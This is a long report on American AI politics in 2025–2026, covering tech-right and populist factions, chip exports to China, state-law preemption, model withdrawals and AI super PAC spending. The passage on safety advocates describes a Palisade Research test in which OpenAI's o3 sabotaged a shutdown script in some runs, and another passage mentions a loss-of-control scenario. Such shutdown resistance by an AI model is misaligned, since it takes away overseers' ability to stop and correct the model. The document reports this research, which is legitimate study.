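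Amy Kremer, a former Tea Party leader who helped organize the rally before the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, is trying to build a popular movement out of this anger as chair of the advocacy group Humans First. "All they care about is power and control and money," she said of the technology billionaires, in Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming*, a summary of a *Washington Post* report. Sacks dismissed her group as "a censorship power play dressed up in safety language." Humans First began as a bipartisan coalition, but its organizers separated the left and right wings after deciding that they needed different political language. Kremer claimed a victory when Trump signed an order on AI oversight, though Sacks had helped to weaken it.

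*The Tech–Trad Alliance* (Ehrett, 2026), an essay in *The New Atlantis*, gives the most developed version of the social conservatives' case. Ehrett argues that conservatives hold what the economist Thomas Sowell called a "constrained vision" of the person. In this view people are finite, belong to particular families and places, and need work for dignity as well as money. He thinks the two camps were bound to separate because AI enthusiasts promise the opposite, a life in which anyone can become anything. He also complains that the "AI race" with China, unlike the race to the Moon, has no finish line and can therefore justify unlimited spending.

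Ehrett's best evidence is a conversation with a prominent Silicon Valley investor who had predicted a flood of new small businesses. Ehrett followed him into the hallway to ask what kinds he meant, and the investor, briefly at a loss, named AI replacements for call centers. Ehrett writes that a single mother who loses her call-center job needs another one now and can't wait for a universal basic income in 2040. One investor's bad answer doesn't prove that the jobs won't come, but Andreessen's argument about employment leaves out cases like hers. Some of Ehrett's other grievances, such as easier access to abortion pills and online gambling, have little to do with AI policy.

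The tech right had offered social conservatives a "tech–family alliance," which Katherine Boyle, an a16z partner, proposed in February 2025. Under her proposal, technology would let parents work from home, make schooling cheaper and give every child a patient tutor. She saw the state as the threat to both sides, but that argument was more persuasive while the other party held power, and by 2025 her allies were running the government she warned about. City Journal compares the coalition to the "fusionism" of the 1960s, which held libertarians and traditionalists together mainly through a common enemy.

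Axios' *How AI fractured the bipartisan anti-Big Tech alliance* reported in November 2025 that the populists who had wanted to break up the largest tech companies were losing influence. That same week, the Justice Department approved Google's $32 billion purchase of the security company Wiz. Brad Littlejohn of American Compass, a populist think tank, told Axios that people in the White House shared his worries about addictive products and market power, but that the president was listening to others.

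### Vance in both camps

Vice President JD Vance claims to belong to both sides, and his career supports the claim. He heard Thiel speak at Yale Law School in 2011 and later called the talk the most significant moment of his time there. He worked for Mithril Capital, which Thiel cofounded, and then started his own fund, Narya, with money from Thiel and Andreessen. By then he was also famous for *Hillbilly Elegy*, his memoir of a family damaged by poverty and addiction in industrial Ohio.

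JD Vance began his vice presidency as an accelerationist. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity," not AI safety, as GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) reports. Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025) reports that he also warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry as it was taking off. A month later he spoke at a16z's American Dynamism Summit. NOTUS's *JD Vance Tries to Bridge the Divide Between Tech and Populism* interprets his appearance there as an attempt to reconcile the factions of Musk and Bannon.

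Vance (2025), in *Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit*, called himself "a proud member of both tribes" and said cheap labor harms both. He argued that companies have little reason to innovate if they can move factories abroad or import low-wage workers, and that countries that manufacture products eventually learn to design them too. In his view, tariffs and limits on immigration would push companies to develop better machines, which would raise wages. The argument reconciles the tribes on trade and factory work but is less convincing on AI, because a machine that can do a whole job may cost a company even less than low-wage workers do.

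Vance's example was the cash machine, which people once expected to put bank tellers out of work. It made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and kept hiring tellers. But teller jobs have fallen steeply since about 2010, as customers switched to banking on their phones. In the same speech, Vance recalled asking a technology executive at a dinner what would replace the sense of purpose people get from work. The executive answered, "Digital, fully immersive gaming." Vance said his wife then texted him under the table that they had to leave.

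Vance took the safety argument more seriously in a May 2025 interview with Douthat (2025), *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*. He said he had read "AI 2027," a scenario by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his coauthors in which companies automate AI research and lose control of what they build. Asked whether the United States could pause if that began to happen, he said he didn't know, because China might carry on. He didn't dismiss the danger as a hoax, but his answer fell well short of supporting a pause.

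Vance sounded more populist as 2026 went on. In a passage quoted in Hand's *J.D. Vance, Ownership Advocate* (2026), he drew on the Catholic idea of a middle way between free markets and socialism, and warned that AI would lead to communism if all the new wealth went to a few. In September he told a Christian podcaster that he sensed "spiritual dark energy" around some AI companies (Lotz, 2026, *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI*). Two weeks later, Sunil reported, he made a milder version of the regulatory capture charge, saying that AI companies asking for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse."

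Vance gave his latest position in a speech at Samford University in Alabama on December 1, 2026, after heavy Republican losses in the midterms. He said the creators of nearly every powerful model, "with the possible exception of Elon Musk," are secular and progressive and will build their worldview into every answer, according to webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026). He claimed that Anthropic's Claude had rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it could not report an intruder's race or gender, but the report gives no details that would let anyone check the story. According to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (2026), he also warned that AI could produce extreme inequality and reduce Americans to wage slavery, and he asked Congress to protect free speech from AI.

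Vance's populism has been mostly about who gets the money from AI and whose opinions appear in the models' output. He has not joined Bannon in asking the government to restrain the companies building AI, but the speech still annoyed free-market conservatives. Rothman (2026), in *JD Vance Adopts Democratic Rhetoric on Wealth Inequality*, accused him of capitulating to the Democrats and thought he would lose support in a Republican primary as a result. Vance is weighing a run for president in 2028, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Political Wire's *JD Vance Embraces Economic Populism* (2026). He would need both tech donors and populist voters.

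### Nvidia's chips and China

Most AI developers train their models on Nvidia's processors, and Chinese companies have struggled to make equivalents in large numbers. China hawks, who want strict limits on the advanced technology China can buy, consider access to these chips the main American advantage, because China has plenty of engineers and electricity.

The 2025 dispute began with the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the Biden administration's export limits. It has much less processing power than Nvidia's best chips, but its fast memory makes it well suited to running trained models. In April the Trump administration began requiring a license to export it to China. Sales stopped, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. In July, after Huang met Trump, the administration reversed the decision, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its H20 revenue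 from China. Twenty security specialists and former officials, including Matt Pottinger, Trump's former deputy national security adviser, called the reversal a "strategic misstep."

On December 8, 2025, Trump went further and said he would allow sales of the H200 in return for a 25 percent cut. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, according to Nvidia's specifications. The same day, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network smuggling H200s and similar chips to China, and the federal prosecutor in Houston called the chips "the building blocks of AI superiority."

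Sacks and Huang reply that Chinese developers who can't buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, and that Huawei will use the income and experience to catch up. They also argue that developers who write their software for Nvidia's chips will find it expensive to switch. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, put this crudely in July 2025, saying the aim was to get the Chinese "addicted" to American technology.

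The sales that followed were too small to test either theory. Chinese regulators raised security concerns about the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025, out of total revenue of $57 billion. In December Sacks himself said that China was rejecting the H200 because it wanted independence in semiconductors. If he was right, allowing sales did little to make China dependent on American chips. China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal in 2015, years before the controls that Sacks could blame for its pursuit of independence. The administration published rules for H200 sales in January 2026 that capped volume and banned military use, and in late February Nvidia said it had yet to earn any revenue under them.

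The hawks can cite one good source in China, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that the bans on advanced chips were his company's problem and that money never had been. His comment suggests that the controls had some effect, though it can't show how much faster DeepSeek would have moved without them.

The hawks have support from both parties in Congress. In October 2025 the Senate passed a defense bill containing the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to China. Nvidia and the White House opposed the provision, and negotiators dropped it in December. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block chip sales much as it can block arms sales. Sacks campaigned against that bill too.

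### Safety advocates on the bootlegger argument

AI safety advocates, who believe advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and want binding precautions, object that the bootlegger argument has no bearing on whether the danger is real. Companies that sell smoke detectors profit from the fear of fire, but fire is still dangerous. Settling the question requires examining the evidence, preferably from people with no financial stake in the answer.

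There is some evidence that AI models can resist being shut down. In May 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of math problems, told it that a script would shut the computer down partway through, and instructed it to allow the shutdown. In 7 of 100 runs, o3 sabotaged the script and kept working. Accelerationists answer that experimenters contrive such situations until a model misbehaves. They have a point, since a laboratory test can't measure how often a model would do this in ordinary use. But the test does show that a model, unlike the toaster Andreessen compares AI to, can disobey a plain instruction to let itself be stopped.

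Sacks made a better argument in August 2025, when he wrote that "doomer" predictions had failed because the leading models were improving at similar speeds and none was pulling ahead. This counts against the scenario in which a single system quickly takes over, but not against the others. He is also right that a few wealthy donors fund much of the safety movement, but the movement's members disagree with one another. Yudkowsky, for example, wants to shut down the AI development that is Anthropic's business.

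### Sacks's investments

Democrats and ethics watchdogs make the charge of self-interest against Sacks himself. On November 30, 2025, *The New York Times* published an analysis of his financial disclosures that, as quoted by AlterNet, counted 708 technology investments, including at least 449 in companies with ties to AI. The *Times* also reported that some of his recommendations went against national security advice and alarmed White House colleagues. Senator Elizabeth Warren and other Democrats had already asked whether he was exceeding his 130-day limit.

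Federal law makes it a crime for officials to take part in decisions that affect their own financial interests, unless they have a waiver. The White House gave Sacks one for crypto in March 2025 and another for AI that summer. Such a waiver states that the official's remaining interest is too small to be likely to affect his work. The crypto waiver said he and his firm had sold more than $200 million in digital assets, at least $85 million of it his own. The AI waiver also relied on sales he had made or begun.

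Sacks called the *Times* a "hoax factory," and his lawyers sent the paper a letter accusing it of setting out to write a hit piece. His spokeswoman said that he had followed the rules and that government service had cost him money. He has a point about the count of 449 AI-related stakes, which doesn't show that he made any decision to enrich himself. Almost every software company now has some tie to AI, and many of the stakes are probably small. The critics' stronger argument is that somebody with so many stakes can hardly make AI policy without affecting his own wealth. The waivers made that lawful, but the public could not judge whether his remaining interests were minor, because the disclosures did not say what they were worth.

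### An ideology, or a way into the room

The historian Quinn Slobodian gives one of the best-documented scholarly accounts of an anti-democratic strain in the movement. In *Crack-Up Capitalism* (2023) he describes investors who want to escape elected governments by creating zones with their own laws, and he can draw on their own statements and spending. Thiel wrote in 2009 that he no longer believed "that freedom and democracy are compatible," and he has funded projects for floating cities and new jurisdictions. The evidence is strong for Thiel and Srinivasan, but it doesn't show that Trump's AI policy follows from their ideas, and measures such as tax breaks and chip licenses can be explained without them.

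Others in the group want nearly the opposite of escape. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska argue that engineers should work for the state again, as many did during the Cold War. *Our Straussian Technocracy*, in Liberties, examines this wish. Ehrett finds the idea attractive but self-serving, since Palantir sells to the state.

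In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), computer scientist Timnit Gebru and philosopher Émile Torres group together transhumanism, effective altruism, accelerationism and several related movements, and trace them to twentieth-century eugenics. They show convincingly that these movements share some authors, donors and hopes for superhuman intelligence. But much of their case that the movements share a politics rests on ancestry and association, and the bundle includes both Andreessen's allies and the people he calls a cult, two groups that have spent years fighting over whether to regulate AI at all.

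The journalist Max Chafkin gives a less philosophical explanation in *The Contrarian* (2021), his biography of Thiel, which treats ideology and the pursuit of power as hard to separate. Palantir's government business grew after Thiel backed Trump in 2016, but that support may not explain all of the growth, because Palantir won the lawsuit that opened a major Army contract to it about a week before Trump was elected. The investors' access is easier to document in Trump's second term, when their former partners hold office and the investors themselves can phone the president. It is usually much harder to establish what any particular call changed.

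## How the dispute has played out in law and at the polls

### The states keep their laws

The tech right's main goal in Congress has been preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws. In 2025, 27 states passed more than 70 AI laws, according to a count cited in The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). That May, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's tax and spending package, and the House passed the bill by a single vote. Both a16z and OpenAI supported the moratorium, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*.

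The Senate took up the package under budget rules that let a simple majority pass it but allow only provisions about spending and revenue. So Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a funding condition that required states to stop enforcing their AI laws if they wanted a share of $500 million in new broadband funds. Critics warned that the wording could also endanger those states' shares of the $42 billion Congress had already set aside for the same program, BEAD.

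Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to preserve her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt laws on children's safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses. But even an exempt law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and opponents argued that companies could use that phrase to challenge almost any rule. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 for her amendment to strike the moratorium. Cruz voted for the amendment once he had lost, so the count overstates the opposition to the moratorium.

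Republican leaders tried again in November, when House Majority Leader Steve Scalise suggested adding preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Top Republicans reject Trump proposal to ban state AI regulation* (Nusca, 2025) described the resistance inside the party. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida called the move "an insult to voters," and Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and Senator Hawley also objected. Negotiators left preemption out of the bill in early December.

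Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025, that directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order required the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considers onerous, and barred states with such laws from the part of their BEAD money that doesn't pay for building networks. It also directed the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to look for ways to override state rules. It called for a draft preemption law that would exempt state rules on children's safety, data center infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI.

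A president may give federal agencies instructions like these, but he can't void a state law. The Constitution makes itself, treaties and acts of Congress supreme over state law, but not executive orders. An agency can sometimes preempt state law with a regulation, but only where Congress has given it power over the subject, and Congress has passed no general law on AI. Congress also sets the terms of federal grants, which limits the president's power to add conditions. That leaves the lawsuits, in which the government has to persuade a judge that a state law breaks an existing rule, for example by compelling speech or burdening trade between states. The trade argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected the pork industry's challenge to a California law whose costs fell mostly on farmers elsewhere.

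The tech right's clearest success came in Colorado. The state's 2024 law required testing and disclosure of AI that makes consequential decisions about people, and Trump's order had singled it out for criticism. Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires notice to people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The lawsuits may only partly explain the change. Polis had doubts about the original law when he signed it, and legislators postponed it in the summer of 2025, before Trump issued his order.

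In July 2026, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's as preempted wherever it conflicts with federal regulation. EPIC answered that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Courts don't have to follow a policy statement, which only sets out how an agency interprets the law.

Most states kept pursuing AI regulation despite Trump's attempt to block it. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story from June, reported that state legislators had introduced more AI bills than the year before and that the White House had given no sign of withholding money. Illinois legislators voted almost unanimously for a bill that would make developers of large models hire an independent auditor, which goes further than the laws in California and New York. But legislators had also become more cautious.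 After governors vetoed or derailed several broad bills, including ones on bias in AI systems, legislators wrote narrower ones on subjects such as chatbots that talk to children.

In Congress, the most serious attempt at a bargain came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their 269-page draft of June 4, 2026, would have blocked for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish how they handle catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. Violations could have cost a company $1 million a day. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson, a former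 Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The bill would stop states from adding obligations for developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

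The midterms then gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. On November 19 Trahan published a revision calling for "floor preemption," under which states could keep laws stricter than the federal one, which would override only weaker laws. That would deny the tech right most of what it wanted from a national standard, because companies would still have to follow the strictest state's law. The revision would need Trump's signature, and Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, expects a veto threat to push Democrats toward lighter rules. By early December 2026, Congress had still not passed a preemption law.

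Few good measurements exist of what differing state AI laws cost start-ups. One widely cited estimate is for privacy laws. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives money from technology companies, projected that fifty different state privacy laws could cost more than $1 trillion over ten years, including at least $200 billion for small businesses. That figure assumes every state passes such a law, and it can't be applied to AI laws.

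Both of the Obernolte–Trahan proposals would do more for the largest developers than for the small companies a16z talks about. California's 2025 disclosure law exempts smaller companies from most of its duties, so few start-ups have to worry about how it differs from New York's. Laws on hiring tools or chatbots do affect start-ups, but both proposals would leave those laws in place. The June draft would, however, have overridden California's law on disclosing training data, which covers developers of any size.

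### Voluntary tests and a forced withdrawal

In April 2026 Anthropic limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations because it was so good at hacking. Basu describes Mythos as the first serious challenge to the policy Sacks had built, which treated China as the main threat and worries about catastrophe as a distraction. By May the White House was considering a 90-day government review of frontier models before their release. Sacks and industry leaders objected that three months was too long in such a fast-moving field and that China would catch up while American companies waited.

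Trump signed a weaker order on June 2. It asks developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, according to a summary by the Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank. It also sets up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can work together on software flaws. Both arrangements are voluntary, and the order says it creates no licensing requirement. The legal site Just Security argued that Trump couldn't lawfully have created one, because the order cites no statute that would allow it.

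Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department invoked export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and the publicly available version, Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) called this a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable. Export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States. Anthropic could hardly check every user's nationality, which is probably why the ban cut off Americans too. The models returned on July 1.

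OpenAI also gave way. On June 26 it confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organizations the government had vetted, the risk-analysis company RANE (2026) reported. OpenAI added that it didn't want such vetting to become the normal way to release models.

An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a de facto licensing system. No published rule requires a company to get a license before selling an AI model, but a developer that has seen the Commerce Department take a competitor's model off the market will find it hard to refuse a "voluntary" request.

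Critics on both the left and right concluded that the framework isn't really voluntary. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, describes it as voluntary "in name only." *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had already called the order an involuntary approval regime in June. The administration reportedly finished the framework's details in August, and The Information reported in November that it was still refusing to release them. This is arguably worse for start-ups than the Biden rules that Andreessen complained about in 2024, because they can't plan around an unpublished standard.

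Some observers doubt that the withdrawal had much to do with safety. One writer in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic, which had angered it by insisting on limits to Claude's military use. The pressure on OpenAI two weeks later suggests that a grudge wasn't the only reason, though OpenAI got milder treatment.

Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, argues in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) that the episode refutes the reason Andreessen and Horowitz gave for backing Trump. They had said they wanted a president who would let AI develop freely, but two years later Trump was restricting the release of models. Masnick argues that they really wanted access. He quotes their complaints in the July 2024 podcast that they had tried and failed to meet Biden and that Gensler had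 never agreed to see them, despite at least six requests. In the same podcast, they spoke warmly of a three-hour dinner with Trump at his golf club.

The quotations show that access mattered a great deal to them. The withdrawal of Fable is weaker evidence, because what Trump did in 2026 doesn't show what his supporters expected in 2024. Sacks also fought the 90-day review, and he had little reason to if the group cared only about being heard. The podcast also provides a partial defense. Horowitz said that "when things start happening that do need regulation, then we should regulate them," and a model that could break into computer systems might qualify. But that principle would support a published testing rule better than a sudden ban.

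### The super PACs and the midterms

In August 2025, donors from a16z and OpenAI started Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate their spending with candidates. It began with about $100 million and sought light regulation and a single national standard for AI. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The network copied Fairshake, a crypto super PAC that a16z also funds. In 2024, Fairshake spent tens of millions of dollars supporting friendly candidates in both parties and attacking its critics.

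A rival network, Public First, started a few months later to support candidates who want stronger safeguards. Like Leading the Future, it has one arm for each party. Its donors include Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic itself gave millions to a related nonprofit on the condition that none of it go to elections.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and coauthor of the RAISE Act, which requires developers of large models to plan against catastrophes. He ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge, working from federal election records, put the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, which was 42 percent of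 everything the two networks spent in the primaries. Leading the Future had wanted to make an example of Bores, and he lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

After the primaries, Leading the Future became much more cautious. By October 26 it had spent only $7.4 million on general election races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis. Only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the super PAC networks had noticed how unpopular AI was becoming.

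The main exception was the Senate race in South Carolina, where the Democrat, Annie Andrews, beat the Republican, Darline Graham, whom she called "Data Center Darline." Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Graham, by Stan's count. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts the total at nearly $4.1 million, including spending in the primary runoff.

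White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch, counted $79 million in AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats. The $250 million in her title also includes crypto spending. The tech right did badly with that money too. Crypto super PACs spent more than $64 million to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown from winning Vance's old Senate seat in Ohio, but he won.

These defeats don't show that voters punished candidates for taking AI money. Democrats won almost every competitive race, and most Republicans in close races lost whether Leading the Future or Public First had backed them. In Alabama, Public First had spent $960,000 in a primary on a Republican who then lost in November. In Colorado, it spent $600,000 against a Republican incumbent, and the Democrat won. Even the upset in South Carolina, which had last elected a Democratic senator in 1998, may have had little to do with AI. Kansas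 elected its first Democratic senator since 1932 on the same night, in a race where AI groups had spent just $81,000.

AI probably still contributed to the Democratic wave in the 2026 midterms. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centers helped Democrats in key races, though Smith (2026) noted in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the main issue.

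The local ballot measures are better evidence, because voters could decide on data centers without choosing a party. Voters decided against the data centers in 40 of 41 cases. Opponents had probably already organized in the places that held these votes, so the result may overstate national hostility to data centers. Someone can also oppose a data center because of electricity bills, water or noise and have no opinion on testing frontier models.

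In a September 2025 Gallup survey cited by The Markup, four out of five Americans wanted lawmakers to put AI safety first. That is a poor result for accelerationists, although some respondents might change their minds if safety meant giving up a product or a job.

Some people in the industry had begun to doubt the strategy before election day. In October Sam Altman, whose company's president was one of Leading the Future's largest donors, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. After the vote, Fairshake's spokesman defended its record, saying it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that nearly all of those wins came in races where Fairshake's candidate was already the favorite, and that about half of the group's $154.5 million had gone to losing campaigns. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million to spend.
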